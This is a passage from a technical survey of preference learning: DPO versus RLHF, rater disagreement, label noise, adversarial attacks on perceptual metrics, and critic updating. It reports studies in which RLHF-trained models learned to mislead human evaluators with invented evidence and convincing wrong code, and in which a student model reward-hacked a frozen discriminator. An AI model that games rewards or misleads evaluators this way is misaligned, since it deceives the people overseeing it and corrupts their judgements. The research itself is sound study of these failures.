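In one experiment, Swamy and colleagues compared training a policy directly on GPT-4o's labels with training it on a reward model's labels. Both methods used pairs of summaries sampled from the starting policy, and they worked about equally well. But when the researchers sampled new summaries from the resulting DPO policy and had the reward model label those, the policy improved again without any new labels from GPT-4o.

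Fresh samples alone are not enough, either. Suppose a developer always treats an expert's answer as preferred and the policy's latest answer as rejected. Swamy and colleagues prove that, with a linear version of the loss, the average update is the same as in supervised training on the expert's answers, so the fresh samples have no effect on it. Unlabelled samples do help in HyPO, because it uses them to measure how far the policy has moved.

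The quality of the judge matters too. Swamy and colleagues used three judges to pick the best summary from the same set of samples. The separate reward model picked best, followed by a policy trained as a judge without a starting model in its loss, and then by the implicit reward from DPO. Using a DPO implicit reward to choose among a DPO policy's own summaries still raised the win rate, but by less than using a separate reward model.

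Fresh samples therefore seem to account for more of the advantage than the separate model does. Tang's shuffled runs used the same preference-model labels as the online runs, but most of the advantage still disappeared on three datasets. HyPO gained 4 to 6 points from fresh samples without any reward model, while the full difference between online and offline DPO in Swamy's experiments was 10 to 12 points. These figures come from differently tuned models and different judges, so subtracting one from the other would not give the reward model's share. The two causes also depend on each other, since a reward model is useful in online training largely because it can label new answers. The policies in these experiments were small by today's standards, although Tang and colleagues report that larger ones did not close the gap.

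## What happens when the assumed model of preference is wrong

Reward models and DPO both usually assume that each answer has one true score, that raters choose between answers as the Bradley–Terry formula predicts, and that the network can represent the right scores or policy. The table lists six ways these assumptions can fail. A network's class is the set of reward functions or policies it can represent with different weights.

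| Error | Example | Which method it harms | Would more of the same data help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters disagree | Some want a short answer and others a long one | Both | No |
| Raters are mistaken | They approve a convincing wrong answer | Both | No |
| Labels are randomly wrong | A rater clicks the wrong button | Both, usually mildly | Partly |
| A trait goes along with quality | The better answers in the data are also longer | Both | Only if the new pairs separate the two |
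| The reward class is too small | The reward model cannot represent the true scores | Reward models | No |
| The policy class is too small | The policy cannot represent the best distribution | Mainly direct training | No |

### Divided raters

Suppose 60% of raters slightly prefer answer A, which is worth 1 to them, and the other 40% strongly prefer answer B, which is worth 5 to them. The answer each group rejects is worth 0 to them. On average, A is worth 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 and B is worth 0.4 × 5 = 2.0. But a comparison records only which answer a rater chose, so 60% of the labels favour A, and the Bradley–Terry fit gives A the higher reward by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

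This result carries over to both RLHF and DPO. If the starting model gives each answer half the time, both methods raise A's share to 60% at β = 1 and to 98% at β = 0.1. At β = 0.1, the average value of an answer falls from 1.3 before training to about 0.62. The Bradley–Terry model fits these labels perfectly, so checking its accuracy would not reveal the mistake, which is to read its score as average benefit.

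*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input. In the paper's example, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on its customers' preferences. Most customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention it less, which is slightly better for the majority and much worse for the students who need the money.

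More comparisons would not solve the problem. If B were worth only 1 to the 40%, the labels would be the same, but A would now be better on average. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm that sees only comparisons can always recover the ranking by average value, even with unlimited data. Fitting numerical ratings by least squares would recover it, if people could report how much an answer is worth to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that giving more weight to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

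### Borda count

When there are more than two answers, the majority's favourite doesn't always get the highest reward. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted rewards rank answers by their Borda count, a voting score that here amounts to the average probability that an answer beats each of the others. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, spread evenly over all pairs, and a reward model that can represent any function.

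Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the others 60% of the time, so its Borda count, taken here as its average win rate, is 0.6. B beats A 40% of the time and always beats C, so its count is 0.7, and C's is 0.2. The Bradley–Terry fit scores B about 0.31 higher than A, although 60% of raters prefer A to B. Without C, A would come first, so adding C changes the winner even though every rater ranks it below B.

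Raters can also exploit this rule. If A's supporters falsely claim to prefer C to B, B's count drops to 0.4 and A wins. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this incentive to misreport, well known in elections, also applies to people who label preferences for AI training.

Their own method, distributional preference learning (DPL), does not settle whose preferences should count, but it can show where raters disagree. Instead of one score per answer, the reward model outputs a distribution of scores. In one version this is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and

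P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. A large σ suggests that something missing from the input affects how people judge the answer.

They tested DPL on a dataset in which half of the labels indicate the more helpful answer and half the more harmless one, without telling the model which was which. The answers explained 0.89 of the variation in scores with the helpfulness labels alone and 0.77 with the harmlessness labels alone, but only 0.53 with the mixture, so the model had detected the conflict. They then used prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixture scored the harmful answer above a safe one for 25.1% of these prompts. A second version of DPL did so for 32.1% when it ranked answers by average score, but for only 13.4% when it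 ranked them by the lowest 1% of each answer's score distribution. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2% either way, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model. They ran these tests on existing pairs of answers and did not train a policy.

### Random label noise

Raters' errors do much less harm when they are unrelated to the answers. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if the errors in judging each answer are independent and come from the same well-behaved distribution, such as a bell curve, the fitted rewards rank answers by their average value.

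Randomly flipped labels mainly make the model less certain. Suppose 90% of raters prefer A to B, but one label in five is flipped. The share of labels favouring A is then 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74%. The model still ranks A above B, but the gap in reward shrinks from 2.20 to 1.05, so either method trains a policy that favours A less strongly than it should.

Chowdhury and colleagues proposed a correction for DPO, which Shashidhar, Ritik and colleagues (2025) explain in *Inducing Robustness in a 2-dimensional Direct Preference Optimisation Paradigm*. If each label has a probability ε of being flipped, the corrected loss is

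[(1 − ε) L(w, l) − ε L(l, w)] / (1 − 2ε),

where L(w, l) is the ordinary loss on the recorded label and L(l, w) is the loss with the label reversed. At ε = 0.2, the weights on the two losses are 1.33 and −0.33. Four times in five the recorded label is right, so on average the loss for the true label gets a weight of 0.8 × 1.33 − 0.2 × 0.33 = 1. The loss for the false label gets 0.2 × 1.33 − 0.8 × 0.33 = 0. The flips therefore cancel out on average, and the same arithmetic works for a reward model.

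The correction requires an estimate of ε and magnifies chance variation when ε is large. At ε = 0.4, for example, the weights are 3 and −2. Shashidhar and colleagues extend noise-robust training to 2D-DPO, a variant of DPO that scores each segment of an answer for qualities such as clarity and safety. During training, they lower the scores of preferred segments and raise those of rejected ones by a random amount between 0 and 1, so that the policy learns from less clear-cut scores.

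For reward models, Lochab and Zhang (2025), in *Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment*, add a small network to an existing model without retraining it. The method works as follows:

1. Discard the pairs in which the existing reward model disagrees with the human label, about 25% of the data.
2. For the remaining answers, train the small network to tell plausible scores from implausible ones, given the reward model's internal state. Adding noise to the plausible scores keeps the network from treating them as exact.
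3. When scoring a new answer, start from the reward model's score and move it towards the value that the small network finds most plausible.

Lochab and Zhang report that refining a reward model's scores raised its average win rate on a benchmark from 42.7% to 46.0%, while three kinds of ensemble scored between 41.1% and 41.9%. The largest gain, about 6 points, was in choosing the more harmless of two answers. They also report that the refined scores delayed reward hacking in reinforcement learning.

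The first step is risky if the disagreement is real. In the example with the divided raters, the reward model ranks A first, so the filter would discard every label from the 40% who strongly prefer B. The corrected DPO loss has a similar problem if the developer counts a minority's choices in the estimate of ε, because it then treats those choices as flipped labels.

### Traits that go along with quality

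If the preferred answer in every pair is both more accurate and longer, the labels are consistent with a preference for either accuracy or length, so both methods may learn to favour length. DPO may be more prone to learning such cues because its implicit reward depends heavily on exact wording.

Developers can reduce this error by collecting pairs in which the longer answer is less accurate, but only if raters choose the more accurate one. If raters prefer length for its own sake, a reward model that fits their choices well will also give longer answers higher scores, and the error then comes from the raters' mistakes.

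### A reward class or policy class that is too small

A reward model may be unable to represent the true scores, just as a feature extractor may lack a feature that people care about. A policy may also be unable to represent the best distribution over answers. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, work out which method does better in each case.

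A simplified version of the example uses a policy with a single adjustable number, θ, that gives answers A, B and C with probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. The starting model has θ = 0, so each answer has a probability of one third. The policy can make C less likely only by favouring A over B or B over A.

Suppose A and B are each worth 1 and C is worth 0. RLHF with the correct reward moves θ away from 0, which favours one of A and B over the other but makes C less likely. At θ = 2, C's probability is only 12%, and with β = 0.1 the average reward minus the KL penalty is 0.82, compared with 0.67 for the starting model. DPO leaves θ at 0, because comparisons of A with C favour a higher θ, comparisons of B with C favour a lower one by the same amount, and A and B are equally preferred. The DPO model therefore produces C a third of the time, however bad C is and however small β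 is.

Now suppose the policy can represent any distribution, but the reward model must give A, B and C the scores φ, −φ and 0. Reward learning fails for the same reason DPO did. The best fit is φ = 0, so all three answers score the same and RLHF leaves the policy unchanged. DPO finds the right policy, which at β = 0.1 produces A and B almost half the time each and C almost never.

Shi and colleagues prove these general results:

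| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy can represent the best distribution** | Both methods find the best policy | DPO is at least as good as RLHF |
| **Policy cannot** | RLHF is at least as good as DPO, online or offline | Either can win; if the two classes match, RLHF and offline DPO are equal and online DPO can beat both |

The lower left cell shows a limit to the argument for online DPO. Shi and colleagues construct a case where the policy class is too small and online DPO does no better than offline DPO, even with a sampling scheme designed to help it.

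The results assume unlimited data, perfect optimization and raters who follow the Bradley–Terry model with one true reward, so they do not cover divided or mistaken raters. Shi and colleagues think a policy is more likely to be misspecified than a reward model of the same size, which fits the view of Swamy and colleagues that judging is simpler than generating.

An experiment tested the theory with GPT-2 Large, a 774-million-parameter model, using an existing harmlessness model as the true reward. With half of the policy's layers frozen and the true reward in use, RLHF did better than online DPO. DPO did better when the whole policy was trained but the reward model was limited to training its last layers. DPO also did better when both were restricted, which the paper attributes to the particularly weak reward model.

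Reward models may have another advantage over DPO when data is limited. Suppose answers have d features, only k of which affect the true reward. For a simple task with two-token answers, Shi and colleagues prove that reward learning can reduce its error to roughly k log d / n after n comparisons, while DPO's error is at least of order d / n. With 1,000 features of which 10 matter, the first figure is about 14 times smaller, leaving constants aside. DPO does worse because it has to learn the reward combined with the starting model's probabilities, and that combination can depend on all d features.

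However, the first rate requires an estimator restricted to k features, which is generally hard to compute. For an efficient estimator, the guaranteed error is of order √(k log d / n). The bound on DPO's error applies only when n is at least about d², where √(k log d / n) is larger than d / n. The proof therefore doesn't show that a practical reward model beats DPO. The GPT-2 experiments suggest that it does, since separate reward models learned more accurately than DPO's implicit reward when they had fewer comparisons to learn from.

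### DPO as a misspecified estimator

The mix of pairs in the dataset can also determine which reward DPO learns. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that DPO picks the implicit reward whose predicted choices are closest to the raters' real choices, from those its policy class can represent. It measures closeness by summing the KL divergence for each pair, weighted by how often the pair occurs in the data. These weights affect the result only when the policy class can't represent the true reward.

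With the same one-number policy, suppose A is worth 1, B 2 and C 0. Nearly all the comparisons are between A and C, and raters choose A over C 73% of the time, as the Bradley–Terry formula predicts. At β = 1, DPO matches this with θ = 1, which gives A, B and C probabilities of 67%, 9% and 24%. The probability of B, the best answer, falls from 33% to 9%, and the average reward falls from 1.0 to 0.85. If nearly all the comparisons had been between A and B, DPO would have given θ = −0.5, raising B to 51% and the average reward to 1.20.

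The failure in this example occurs even though nothing is wrong with the labels, and it would occur with any number of them. Good coverage does not prevent it either, since the starting model gives each answer a third of the time. RLHF would have raised the average reward with either dataset if the reward model had learned the true reward.

Their remedy, AuxDPO, gives each answer in the dataset an extra adjustable number, δ, and adds it to the implicit reward. The extra numbers account for the part of the true reward that the policy cannot represent. In the example, the true rewards split into two parts:

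(1, 2, 0) = −0.5 × (1, −1, 0) + (1.5, 1.5, 0).

The first part is an implicit reward the policy can represent, with θ = −0.5, and the second is the set of δ values. The comparisons of A with C now fit a gap of −0.5 + 1.5 = 1, so they no longer push the policy towards A. A penalty keeps the δ values from accounting for anything that should change the policy.

Gopalan and colleagues tested AuxDPO on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. Llama-3.1-8B answered 25.4% of them correctly before training. After training on a general preference dataset, it answered 27.1% correctly with DPO and 39.3% with AuxDPO. When the training pairs came from MMLU-Pro itself, it answered 46.6% correctly with DPO and 52.0% with AuxDPO.

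AuxDPO's gains are large, but they may not all come from fixing misspecification, since an adjustable number for every answer could also compensate for mislabelled pairs. The tests compared AuxDPO with DPO and two of its variants, but not with RLHF. MMLU-Pro measures whether answers are correct, not whether people like them. The theory also assumes a β much larger than the usual 0.1. Nobody knows how far the true reward usually lies from what a policy with billions of parameters can represent.

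### Evaluators who approve wrong answers

All the remedies so far assume that most raters can recognize a good answer. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested how training a model to win people's approval affects their judgement.

Wen and colleagues used two tasks with known answers. In one, the model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the other, the model wrote a program. Evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether it worked, and they could run their own tests. Wen and colleagues recruited 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python, paid them more for correct verdicts, and didn't tell them whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

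Wen and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter policies with PPO. For the reading task, they trained one reward model on people's verdicts about similar arguments and another on general preferences collected by Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. The programming task had too few human verdicts to train a reward model. In a pilot study, evaluators had mostly relied on a few simple tests, so Wen and colleagues rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests for each problem. This reward correlated with human verdicts at 0.59, almost as well as the evaluators' verdicts correlated with each other (0.63).

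After training, evaluators approved the models' outputs more often, but the share of correct outputs barely rose. On reading, approval rose by 6.0 points with the task-specific reward model and 9.4 points with the general one. On programming, it rose by 14.3 points. The table shows how often evaluators were wrong and how often they approved an incorrect output.

| Task and reward | Evaluators wrong, before | Evaluators wrong, after | Incorrect outputs approved, before | Incorrect outputs approved, after |
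|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

In the first row, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. They used the full three minutes on the reading task and spent slightly longer on the programs written after training, so they had not become careless. Between 71% and 90% of evaluators had higher error rates, depending on the setting.

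The arguments for wrong answers had become more consistent, and their invented evidence, such as statistics, had become more convincing. The incorrect programs were more complex and harder to read, but often passed every test the evaluators wrote. One passed only 27% of the benchmark's own tests, while the earlier model's program, which evaluators had found easier to reject, passed 58%.

As a check, Wen and colleagues also trained policies with rewards based on whether the output was correct. Correctness improved, and the wrong outputs misled people far less often, so reinforcement learning alone was not the cause. The policies trained on imperfect rewards had learned to exploit weaknesses that those rewards shared with the evaluators.

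People's choices determine which of two poems they enjoy more, but they are only evidence of whether an answer is correct, and that evidence becomes less reliable once a policy has been trained for their approval. A developer who checked these models only by asking people would have seen an improvement of 6 to 14 points that was almost entirely false. More careful judges can reduce the problem. The reading task's answer key, for instance, came from several people who had worked without a time limit.

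The experiment used small models that are now old, and it doesn't show how evaluators with more time or expertise would have done. It also didn't include direct preference training, such as DPO. DPO would use the same mistaken labels, but because it doesn't search for new outputs that score well, the model might learn fewer ways to mislead people.

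## Whether feature-space distances can be fooled

The guarantee for feature matching is only as good as its error bound, ε. Researchers looking for images and sounds that make the error large have found them easily.

A network's features can change a lot when an image changes in ways people can't see, and change little when the differences are obvious. A single crude feature can show both errors. Suppose a grey patch has 64 × 64 pixels with values from 0 to 1, and the feature is the sum of half the pixels, scattered over the patch, minus the sum of the rest. Raising every pixel in the first half by 0.01 and lowering the rest by 0.01 is invisible, but it changes the feature by 41 because all 4,096 small changes add up. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel, and typically change it by about 0.6. Shuffling the pixels within each half turns a photograph into noise but doesn't change the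 feature at all.

A feature-space distance can be oversensitive, so that its score changes even though the picture looks the same. It can also lose information and give the same score to a completely different picture. The second error is more worrying in training because a policy could then get a good score for an output that people would reject at a glance.

### Invisible changes that flip a metric

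Ghildyal and Liu (2023), in *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, tested metrics for oversensitivity with the BAPPS patches that Zhang and colleagues had used for LPIPS. They kept the 12,227 samples in which everyone had chosen the same distorted patch as closer to the original. They then slightly altered the patch that each metric ranked closer until the metric ranked it further away than the other one. A person would still make the same choice after the alteration, so every change in the metric's ranking is an error.

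They used three attacks on six metrics. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes how the score depends on each pixel and moves all pixels by the same amount in the harmful direction, by up to about 6 of the 255 brightness levels. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes up to 30 much smaller steps, recomputing the direction each time, and changes each pixel by at most about 4 levels in total. The one-pixel attack changes a single pixel and needs only the metric's scores, not its gradient. The table gives flip rates for samples where the metric had agreed with people. WaDIQaM-FR is another learned metric of image quality.

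| Metric | Agreement before the attack | Flipped by FGSM | Flipped by PGD | Flipped by one pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel distance | 79.7% | 39% | 24% | 43% |
| SSIM | 80.8% | 70% | 54% | 18% |
| WaDIQaM-FR | 83.3% | 87% | 100% | 31% |
| LPIPS (AlexNet) | 92.4% | 64% | 78% | 82% |
| LPIPS (VGG) | 89.8% | 77% | 88% | 66% |
| DISTS | 91.3% | 27% | 21% | 67% |

LPIPS agreed with human judgements far more often than pixel distance did, but a PGD attack removed most of that agreement. After the attack, LPIPS with AlexNet still matched human judgements on only 20% of all samples, compared with 61% for pixel distance. DISTS still matched them on 72%, so a learned metric need not be fragile against this attack. However, changing a single pixel reversed DISTS's rankings more often than those of pixel distance.

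Pixel distance resisted attack fairly well because it can't change by more than the picture does, so an attack can flip only samples in which the two patches are nearly tied. Its robustness therefore depends on the test set. On larger pictures from an image-compression contest, PGD flipped pixel distance in 80% to 99.5% of samples, depending on the resolution, and LPIPS in nearly all of them. On a third dataset, where Ghildyal and Liu kept only pictures with a clear favourite, the flip rates at the higher of two resolutions were 6% for pixel distance, 73% for LPIPS and 4% for DISTS.

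The changes PGD made to fool LPIPS averaged little more than one brightness level. Ghildyal and Liu checked by eye that the changes were invisible, but did not ask viewers to repeat their choices.

They also tested whether images made to fool one metric fool others. Their attack shifted pixels slightly instead of changing their brightness, and they selected 2,726 images on which it had reversed the ranking given by LPIPS with AlexNet. These images affected all 15 metrics tested, five traditional formulas and ten learned metrics, but usually not by much. Pixel distance and SSIM each reversed 4% of the rankings they had originally got right, and DISTS and LPIPS with VGG each reversed 6%. The highest rate was 31%. Adding 20 steps of PGD raised the rates to 12% for pixel distance, 33% for DISTS and 43% for LPIPS with VGG. Many of the errors are therefore specific to one network, but a stronger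 attack finds more that several networks share.

All these attacks push a good image away from the reference, whereas a policy in training tries to get closer to it. Ghildyal and Liu also tested this second direction, on LPIPS with AlexNet. They used PGD to alter the patch that everyone had rejected, and in 59.9% of samples it then scored closer to the reference than the patch everyone had chosen. Such a patch still looks worse, but LPIPS would reward a policy for producing it.

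### Metamers that people can't recognize

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, studied lost information. A model metamer is an artificial image or sound that produces nearly the same activations in a network as a natural one. They made metamers as follows:

1. Pass a natural image or sound through the network and record the activations at one stage.
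2. Start from white noise and pass it through the same network.
3. Adjust the noise by gradient descent, leaving the network alone, until its activations at that stage match the recorded ones.
4. Keep the result only if the match is much better than for random pairs of natural examples and the network assigns both to the same class.

Every later stage then matches as well, because it receives the same input. Earlier stages generally don't match.

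In each experiment, about 20 people sorted the images into 16 categories or picked, from a list of 793 words, the one in the middle of a two-second sound clip. If the network discarded only what people also disregard, people should recognize the metamers. They mostly recognized those from early stages, but recognition declined from stage to stage in all ten standard vision networks. At the last stages it was close to chance, which is about 6% for 16 categories. The networks classified the metamers as reliably as the natural images. Many late-stage metamers looked like noise, and those from two speech-recognition networks sounded like noise.

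The training task made little difference. Networks trained without labels had the same problem, as did those trained on images with altered textures to make them rely more on shape. People recognized a network's metamers best when other networks recognized them too, which suggests that each network ignores some things that others don't.

Adversarial training, which teaches a network to give the right answer despite small perturbations designed to fool it, made metamers easier to recognize in both vision and hearing. Late-stage metamers were still much harder to recognize than natural images. Among 25 adversarially trained vision networks, those that resisted attacks better did not have significantly more recognizable metamers. A developer who makes a metric less sensitive to invisible changes therefore can't assume that it now registers the visible changes it used to miss.

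A distance that uses only a network's final features can be fooled by a late-stage metamer, an image that closely matches the original in those features but can look like noise to a person. LPIPS would probably still rate a noise-like metamer as far from the original, because it adds up differences from several layers, including early ones.

### A better FID without better pictures

FID is in that position, since it uses only the features just before the classifier's output. Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*, note that a single linear step separates these 2,048 features from the scores for ImageNet's classes. They also mapped which parts of a generated portrait affected FID most. ImageNet has no class for people or faces, and these parts were usually outside the face, in areas classified as a seat belt, a bow tie or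 an academic cap.

Matching how often accessories appear in real images can therefore lower FID. Suppose 10% of real portraits show a seat belt but only 5% of generated ones do. Discarding just over half of the generated portraits without a belt raises the share to 10%. Any feature that records only seat belts then matches perfectly, even though the remaining faces are unchanged.

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues did this for all classes at once. They counted how many real images the classifier put in each class, then kept the same number of generated images in that class. Across five datasets of faces, cats, cars, places and dogs, FID fell by 8% to 11%. To check whether the sets had really improved, they recomputed the distance with features from other networks. For faces, it fell by 8.5% with another ImageNet classifier but by only 0.7% with CLIP, which was trained on captioned images. Most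 of the gain therefore appeared only with features from networks trained on ImageNet's classes.

A difference of 10% might be too small for viewers to notice, so they looked for a larger one. They generated 250,000 images, weighted them to minimize FID, and then drew 50,000 images according to the weights. This lowered FID much further, again without changing the generator.

The right share of seat belts is part of what makes a collection of pictures realistic, as defenders of FID could argue. But FID gives such details more weight than most viewers would, and developers mostly read a lower FID as a sign of better pictures.

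### Three repairs

*R-LPIPS* (Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues, 2023) applies adversarial training to LPIPS. It refits the channel weights to the BAPPS choices, but before each update it searches for the small perturbation of one patch that raises the loss most. Training then lowers the loss on the perturbed patch, which favours channels that small perturbations hardly affect. Averaged over the six types of distortion, agreement with people was 69.2% for R-LPIPS and 69.8% for ordinary LPIPS. When PGD perturbed one patch, agreement was 62.4% for R-LPIPS and 59.9% for LPIPS. Adversarial training therefore made LPIPS only slightly more robust, with a small loss of agreement on unperturbed patches.

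LipSim limits how sensitive the network can be. Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues (2023), in *LipSim*, built it from layers that never move two inputs further apart, so the whole network has the property

‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖ ≤ ‖δ‖,

where δ is the perturbation and f(x) is the feature vector. This is the same kind of limit that makes pixel distance hard to attack. They trained the network to imitate DreamSim's features and then adjusted it on DreamSim's human choices.

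LipSim also comes with a guarantee for each comparison. If m is the gap between the two candidates' distances to the reference x, and f(x₀) and f(x₁) are the candidates' feature vectors of length 1, then no change to the reference smaller than

R = m / ‖f(x₀) − f(x₁)‖

can reverse the ranking. With distances of 0.30 and 0.50 and feature vectors 0.8 apart, R is 0.20/0.8 = 0.25. This is a very small change. Spread evenly over a colour picture of 224 × 224 pixels, it amounts to about a sixth of one brightness level per value.

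On ordinary pictures, one version of LipSim agreed with people on 85.6% of the test choices, about 10 points below DreamSim's 96.2%. Its answers were correct and guaranteed to stay so on 62.9% of the choices for changes of size 0.14, and on 35.4% for changes of size 0.28. Real attacks did less damage than the guarantee allows for. Under attacks of size 2, LipSim still agreed with people on 72.2% of the choices, while DreamSim's agreement fell to 0.9%.

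The most successful repair starts from CLIP. Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, used two kinds of adversarial training. The version without labels minimizes

max over δ of ‖φ_orig(x) − φ(x + δ)‖²,

where φ_orig is the original CLIP image network and φ the new one. The new network learns to give a perturbed picture the features that the old one gave the clean picture. The other version trains on ImageNet's labels. The distance between two images then depends on the angle between their feature vectors, as in DreamSim.

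They also tested the earlier repairs with a strong attack on the reference image, because changing that image affects both comparisons at once. The table shows agreement with people on NIGHTS, the dataset of unanimous human choices used to train DreamSim. One attack could change every pixel value by up to 4 levels out of 255, and the other could make any change with a total size of up to 3.

| Metric | No attack | Up to 4 levels per value | Total size up to 3 |
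|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 87.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| DreamSim | 96.2% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| R-LPIPS | 71.6% | 16.2% | 26.9% |
| LipSim (its most robust version) | 85.1% | 32.8% | 53.1% |
| Robust CLIP, trained without labels | 90.6% | 74.3% | 66.1% |
| Robust CLIP, trained with labels | 92.3% | 81.9% | 78.5% |
| Robust CLIP without labels, then adjusted on NIGHTS | 95.3% | 85.6% | 81.6% |

Guessing would score 50%, so under attack R-LPIPS was wrong far more often than right. Robust CLIP agreed with people more often than ordinary CLIP even without an attack. This is unusual, because adversarial training normally reduces accuracy somewhat. Croce and colleagues suggest that adversarial training suppresses meaningless features, so the model relies more on those that people also use.

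The repair works less well for small patches. On BAPPS, the agreement of robust CLIP trained without labels fell from 74.0% to 19.0% under attack. Adjusting it on NIGHTS also lowered the share of safe pictures it classified correctly in a test of filtering unsafe images, from 88.6% to 78.4%.

Robust CLIP may also lose less of the information that people use. Croce and colleagues started from a grey image and changed its pixels until its features pointed in the same direction as a photograph's. The result was noise with ordinary CLIP, much like a late-stage metamer, but the right subject appeared with robust CLIP. They showed example pictures and did not test whether people could recognize them. Still, this experiment is closer to training than flipping a ranking is, because it starts far from the target and moves towards it.

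### Does an attack predict what training will find?

One view is that training is itself an attack on the perceptual loss. The loss passes a gradient back to every pixel, which is the information PGD uses, and training follows that gradient for many thousands of steps, whereas PGD took at most 30. If an invisible pattern lowers the loss faster than a better picture does, the gradient points towards the pattern, so the policy can learn to produce it without any intent to deceive.

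The opposing view is that an attacker has much more freedom than a policy. PGD can set each pixel of one picture separately, using that picture's reference, whereas a policy has to produce all its pictures with one set of weights. A trick that works for a single picture is therefore of little use to the policy. Metamers also begin as noise, while a policy usually starts from a model that already makes plausible pictures. When Feather and colleagues added a penalty for rough images to their search, the metamers became more recognizable, though still far less so than natural images. With a policy-gradient method, the policy gets only one score per picture, so it would have to find the right combination of thousands of tiny changes by chance.

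Flip rates are also a poor guide to which metric to train on. Pixel distance resisted PGD better than LPIPS on BAPPS, but networks trained to minimise pixel distance produce blurred averages.

The best evidence for accidental exploitation concerns FID. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues describe an image generator, FastGAN, whose discriminator was built on a network pretrained on ImageNet. Its FID was comparable to that of the older generator StyleGAN2, but people rated its pictures as worse. The discriminator rewarded some of the same ImageNet features that FID measures, so the generator learned to reproduce them even though nobody had tried to manipulate FID. *Fréchet Wavelet Distance* (2023) reports a similar error on celebrity portraits, where the generator with worse pictures got the better FID because its images matched the real ones more closely in ImageNet class. The judgement that its pictures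 were worse comes from researchers who were proposing a rival metric.

These cases suggest that ordinary training readily exploits what a network's features leave out, at least when the training signal and the metric come from similar networks. They provide little evidence about invisible perturbations, which have been demonstrated through deliberate attacks. An invisible pattern also does less harm because it doesn't make the picture look worse, although the policy may stop making improvements that people would notice.

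A developer can look for either problem by measuring the outputs with a second network, but the choice of network matters. In the experiment with faces, a developer who used the second ImageNet classifier would still have seen most of the false improvement, while one who used CLIP would have found out that it was false.

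## Whether updating the critic prevents reward hacking

Policies can exploit both frozen reward models and frozen features, which is the main reason to keep training the critic. Researchers can test whether this prevents reward hacking by training one policy against a frozen critic and another against the same kind of critic that keeps learning. Most studies of updated critics change several other things as well. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Chi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a comparison in which only the updating differs.

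The result also depends on whether the updates use new judgements of quality, as a reward model's updates usually do and a discriminator's do not.

### GAD with a frozen and an updated discriminator

Chi and colleagues' method, generative adversarial distillation (GAD), trains a small model, the student, to imitate a larger one, the teacher, using only the teacher's text. Their teacher was GPT-5-Chat, and their students were Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Training works as follows:

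1. Collect one teacher answer to each of 200,000 prompts written by chatbot users. These references stay the same throughout.
2. Warm up both networks for one pass through the data. The student trains on the teacher's answers with cross-entropy. The discriminator, a copy of the student with a layer that outputs a score, learns to score the teacher's answer above the student's.
3. Have the student write eight answers to each prompt, score them with the discriminator, and update the student with GRPO.
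4. Pair each of the eight answers with the teacher's answer and update the discriminator with the Bradley–Terry loss, always treating the teacher's answer as preferred.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for two more passes through the data.

For the frozen version, Chi and colleagues warmed up the student in the same way, trained a discriminator on its answers for two passes, then froze the discriminator and used it as the reward. After about 300 steps the student's answers became far too long, with some reaching 1,300 tokens, compared with an average of 329 for the teacher's answers on the main test set. With the updated discriminator, they saw no reward hacking over thousands of steps. The whole run took about 2,400 steps, a third of them warm-up.

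A simplified example shows how updating the discriminator can stop answers from growing longer. Suppose the teacher's answers average 330 tokens and the student's 320, so the discriminator gives length a small positive weight. If the discriminator is then frozen, the student can keep raising its score by writing more. If the discriminator keeps learning and the student's answers reach 430 tokens, the teacher's answers are now 100 tokens shorter. The Bradley–Terry gradient for the length weight is proportional to the difference in length, so it pushes the weight down about ten times as hard as the original 10-token difference pushed it up.

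The updated discriminator limited the length of the student's answers but didn't match it to the teacher's. The 14-billion-parameter student averaged 322 tokens before training and 439 after, a third more than the teacher. Chi and colleagues also evaluated only checkpoints whose answers had an acceptable length, so their reported scores would not show whether any checkpoint had become too wordy.

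Little else restrained the model in the run with the frozen discriminator, because GAD's KL penalty had a weight of only 0.001. A perfect discriminator can stay frozen if the penalty has a weight of 1, as in the earlier two-answer example. A stronger penalty might have delayed the failure. Chi and colleagues describe the failure in terms of the answers' length and departure from the teacher's patterns, but don't report how people rated the answers.

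### Keeping the two networks balanced

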